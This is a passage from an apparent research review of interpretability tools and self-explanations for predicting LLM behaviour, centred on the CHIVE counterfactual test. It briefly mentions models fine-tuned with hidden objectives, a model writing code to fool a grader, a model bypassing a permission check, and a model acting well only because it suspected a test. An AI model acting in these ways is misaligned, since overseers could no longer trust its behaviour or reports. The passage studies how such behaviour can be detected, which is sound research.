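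Explanations also reduced a general tendency to predict that a model would change its answer when it actually kept it. Without an explanation, Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 39% of such cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 17%. Explanations reduced these rates to 20% and 12%. If the tested models kept their answers in 65% of all pairs, this reduction alone would account for Qwen 3 32B's whole 11.9-point gain as a predictor. A useful control would be to tell predictors only that small edits usually don't change the answer.

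As in Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped better predictors less. They raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 points and that of the other three by 11 or 12.

### Finding odd behaviour and testing its causes

The negative result comes from *Would this change your answer?* by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. They built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a chat model's responses and finds out what causes it:

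1. Sample: the tested model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. Investigate: Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. The tested model answers each version 30 times, and another model uses the yes/no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
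4. Verify: Opus rates how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high ratings.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b".

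CHIVE turns such experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim states that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE discards claims where the change fell between 15 and 50 points. The table applies these cut-offs to some of the edits in the randomNum investigation.

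| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | −70 | True |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% | −43 | Discarded |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | −13 | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

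The wide gap between the cut-offs keeps random variation from deciding the labels. If a behaviour occurs half of the time, two sets of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 20 percentage points. False claims are still hard to spot, because they come from ideas that Opus thought worth testing. For example, many people would expect a comment explaining the parameters to prevent the error.

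Three filters remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict. A claim stays only if its cause is concrete, the result holds when another agent makes the same edit, and the edit changes one thing. The filters and a step to balance true and false claims reduced the set for Gemma from 4,433 claims to 1,294. An investigation costs about $2, so CHIVE can produce far more test cases than the 50 that Ye and colleagues built by hand for each HotpotQA task.

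### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how it learns to do this. A second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.
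- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at a token, each with a short label.

The predictor read the transcript, which contains the prompt and the model's response, and gave a probability that the claim was true. With a tool, it could also make up to five queries. The table shows the AUC for three predictors.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
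| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, let it reason before answering, or removed the filters. They also had Claude Fable 5 search for better prompts and settings for the tools for a night, and it found none. When they varied the number of queries and the amount of output per query, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 and every 95% interval included zero, so a very small benefit is still possible.

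The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not that the feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the cause for only three (0.6%). It contained weaker hints for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims whose edit had no effect. Adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by just 0.001.

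Some explanations misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

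Better tools might make explanations more useful for prediction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes current oracles as vague and prone to making things up, but its improvements to training made them only marginally more capable.

### Why did one experiment succeed and the other fail?

Written explanations give reasons, which the activation readers almost never do, but this can't fully explain why written explanations help. Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the tested models' own explanations of the behaviour that CHIVE had found. Without special training, these explanations helped none of five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3-8B wrote some of them, although its explanations had closed 29% of the gap in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. CHIVE ran this model without reasoning, which may have contributed to the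 different result, but the tasks also differ in several ways.

Mayne and colleagues' descriptions of patients, employees and other people contain 8 to 13 features, and the second case changes at most two of them, so a model that lists its most important factors will often include the changed ones. A CHIVE prompt, by contrast, can be more than a thousand tokens long, and the cause can be as small as a parameter name.

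CHIVE also selects for surprising behaviour, so the model's stated reason is more likely to be wrong. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and all 30 responses included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, only 4 responses included it.

The predictors in CHIVE also start with more information. Even without an explanation, they see the model's full response, while Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only which of the two answers the model gave.

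The balance of true and false claims may also contribute. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did. About half of the claims were true, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Predictors given Mayne and colleagues' explanations also predicted fewer changes, which would raise their accuracy if the models usually kept their answers. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers would show how much this balance matters.

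### Success on models with a hidden trait

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because the tools had clearly helped auditors in earlier tests. In those tests, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden trait, such as a secret objective, and an auditor tried to discover it.

Such audits are easier for a tool that reads activations, because the hidden trait is often absent from the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the predictor can already see the cause, because it is always in the prompt, but has to pick it out from everything else there.

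The scores also measure different things. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a language model rates how relevant an activation oracle's description is to the hidden trait. A tool can score well by naming the trait, even if it doesn't predict how any edit would change the model's behaviour.

### What the results imply for attributions

The tools' failure isn't evidence that attributions would fail. An activation reader describes what a model represents at a token, but the tools' descriptions didn't link causes to behaviour. Attributions are meant to supply that link by scoring how much a token contributed to the model's output.

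The success of self-explanations also doesn't mean that attributions would succeed. GPT-5.2 wrote that the employee's short time at the company was the strongest sign that she would leave, which implies that a longer time would make leaving less likely. A reader can't infer from a high attribution score on "0–2 years" what would happen if the text said "3–5 years". The closest direct evidence comes from the small chat models in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where naming the highest-scoring sentence helped a predictor but naming the highest-scoring token did not.

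CHIVE's claims could be used to test attribution methods directly. For the randomNum error, P would contain the two parameter names, and the attribution would explain the part of the response that gives the wrong range. A high f would predict that renaming the parameters changes the behaviour. Renaming either parameter alone removes most of the errors, so a good attribution should give both names high scores.

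LIME, SHAP and word deletion would break one of the test's rules because they edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues allow only tools that read the model, since a tool that edits the prompt could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. Attention weights or gradients on the original prompt would be allowed. To include LIME fairly, researchers would have to let the predictor that gets no attribution run the model on as many edited prompts as LIME does.

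### Do models know things about themselves that others cannot?

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence of privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

The advantage can be explained more simply, without assuming that GPT-5.2 has any information about how it reached its first answer. If it has learned to treat a short time at a company as a warning sign, it will mention this in its explanation and apply it to the next employee. Some prompts also asked for the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer.

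A stricter test trains two models on the same records of one model's behaviour. If that model learns to predict itself better than the other model does, it must be using something that isn't in the records. Results from this test are split:

- Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024 for questions about how a model would respond in hypothetical situations, according to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.
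- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found it for three kinds of explanation, even when the other model was more capable. One kind described the effects of removing parts of the input, which is close to what attributions measure.
- Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about themselves and the same number about each other. In both directions, the outsider did as well as the model itself.

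The models in the CHIVE study learned to predict behaviour. In a larger training run, Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's AUC on new claims about itself, but it seems to have learned this from the examples, as an outsider could. The researchers suggest that a model's privileged access to itself may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the behaviour is so varied.

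An advantage on this test could also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. In other cases, a model that seems to know itself does no better than an outsider given the same text. For example, a model can sometimes report its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes work in which a different model reported that temperature equally well from the same prompt and output.

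Singh and colleagues found the same problem in experiments where models predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did only slightly better than always guessing the most common label.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This affects whether an explanation has to come from the model itself. In Mayne and colleagues' results, replacing a model's own explanation with another model's loses only a small part of the benefit.

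### Why predict an experiment that anyone can run?

One can test whether renaming the parameters would fix Gemma's error by renaming them and running the model again. In their work on attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommended running the model on edited inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues use their test as a proxy for questions that no experiment can answer, and they agree that good predictions on it have no use in themselves. For example, a model might have avoided causing harm only because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. To check this by experiment, researchers would have to convince the model that it could seriously hurt someone, which is very hard to do. They have less reason to trust a tool on questions like this if it can't identify causes that they can check.

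A proxy is only useful if it resembles the real cases. In a post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers acknowledge two differences between CHIVE and those cases. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, while in its safety reports Anthropic uses these tools on more complex behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. These reports also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what it would have done otherwise.

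The researchers argue that the second difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a report says that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought this was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check if it had not thought so, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on these tools. In a comment on the post, a co-author of the paper adds that the test favours predictors that only read text, because every cause is something in the prompt that an edit can change. He considers the result evidence against the tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them.

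Another defence is that these tools are meant to suggest possible causes, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data contained badly translated examples. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two versions of Claude Opus and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.
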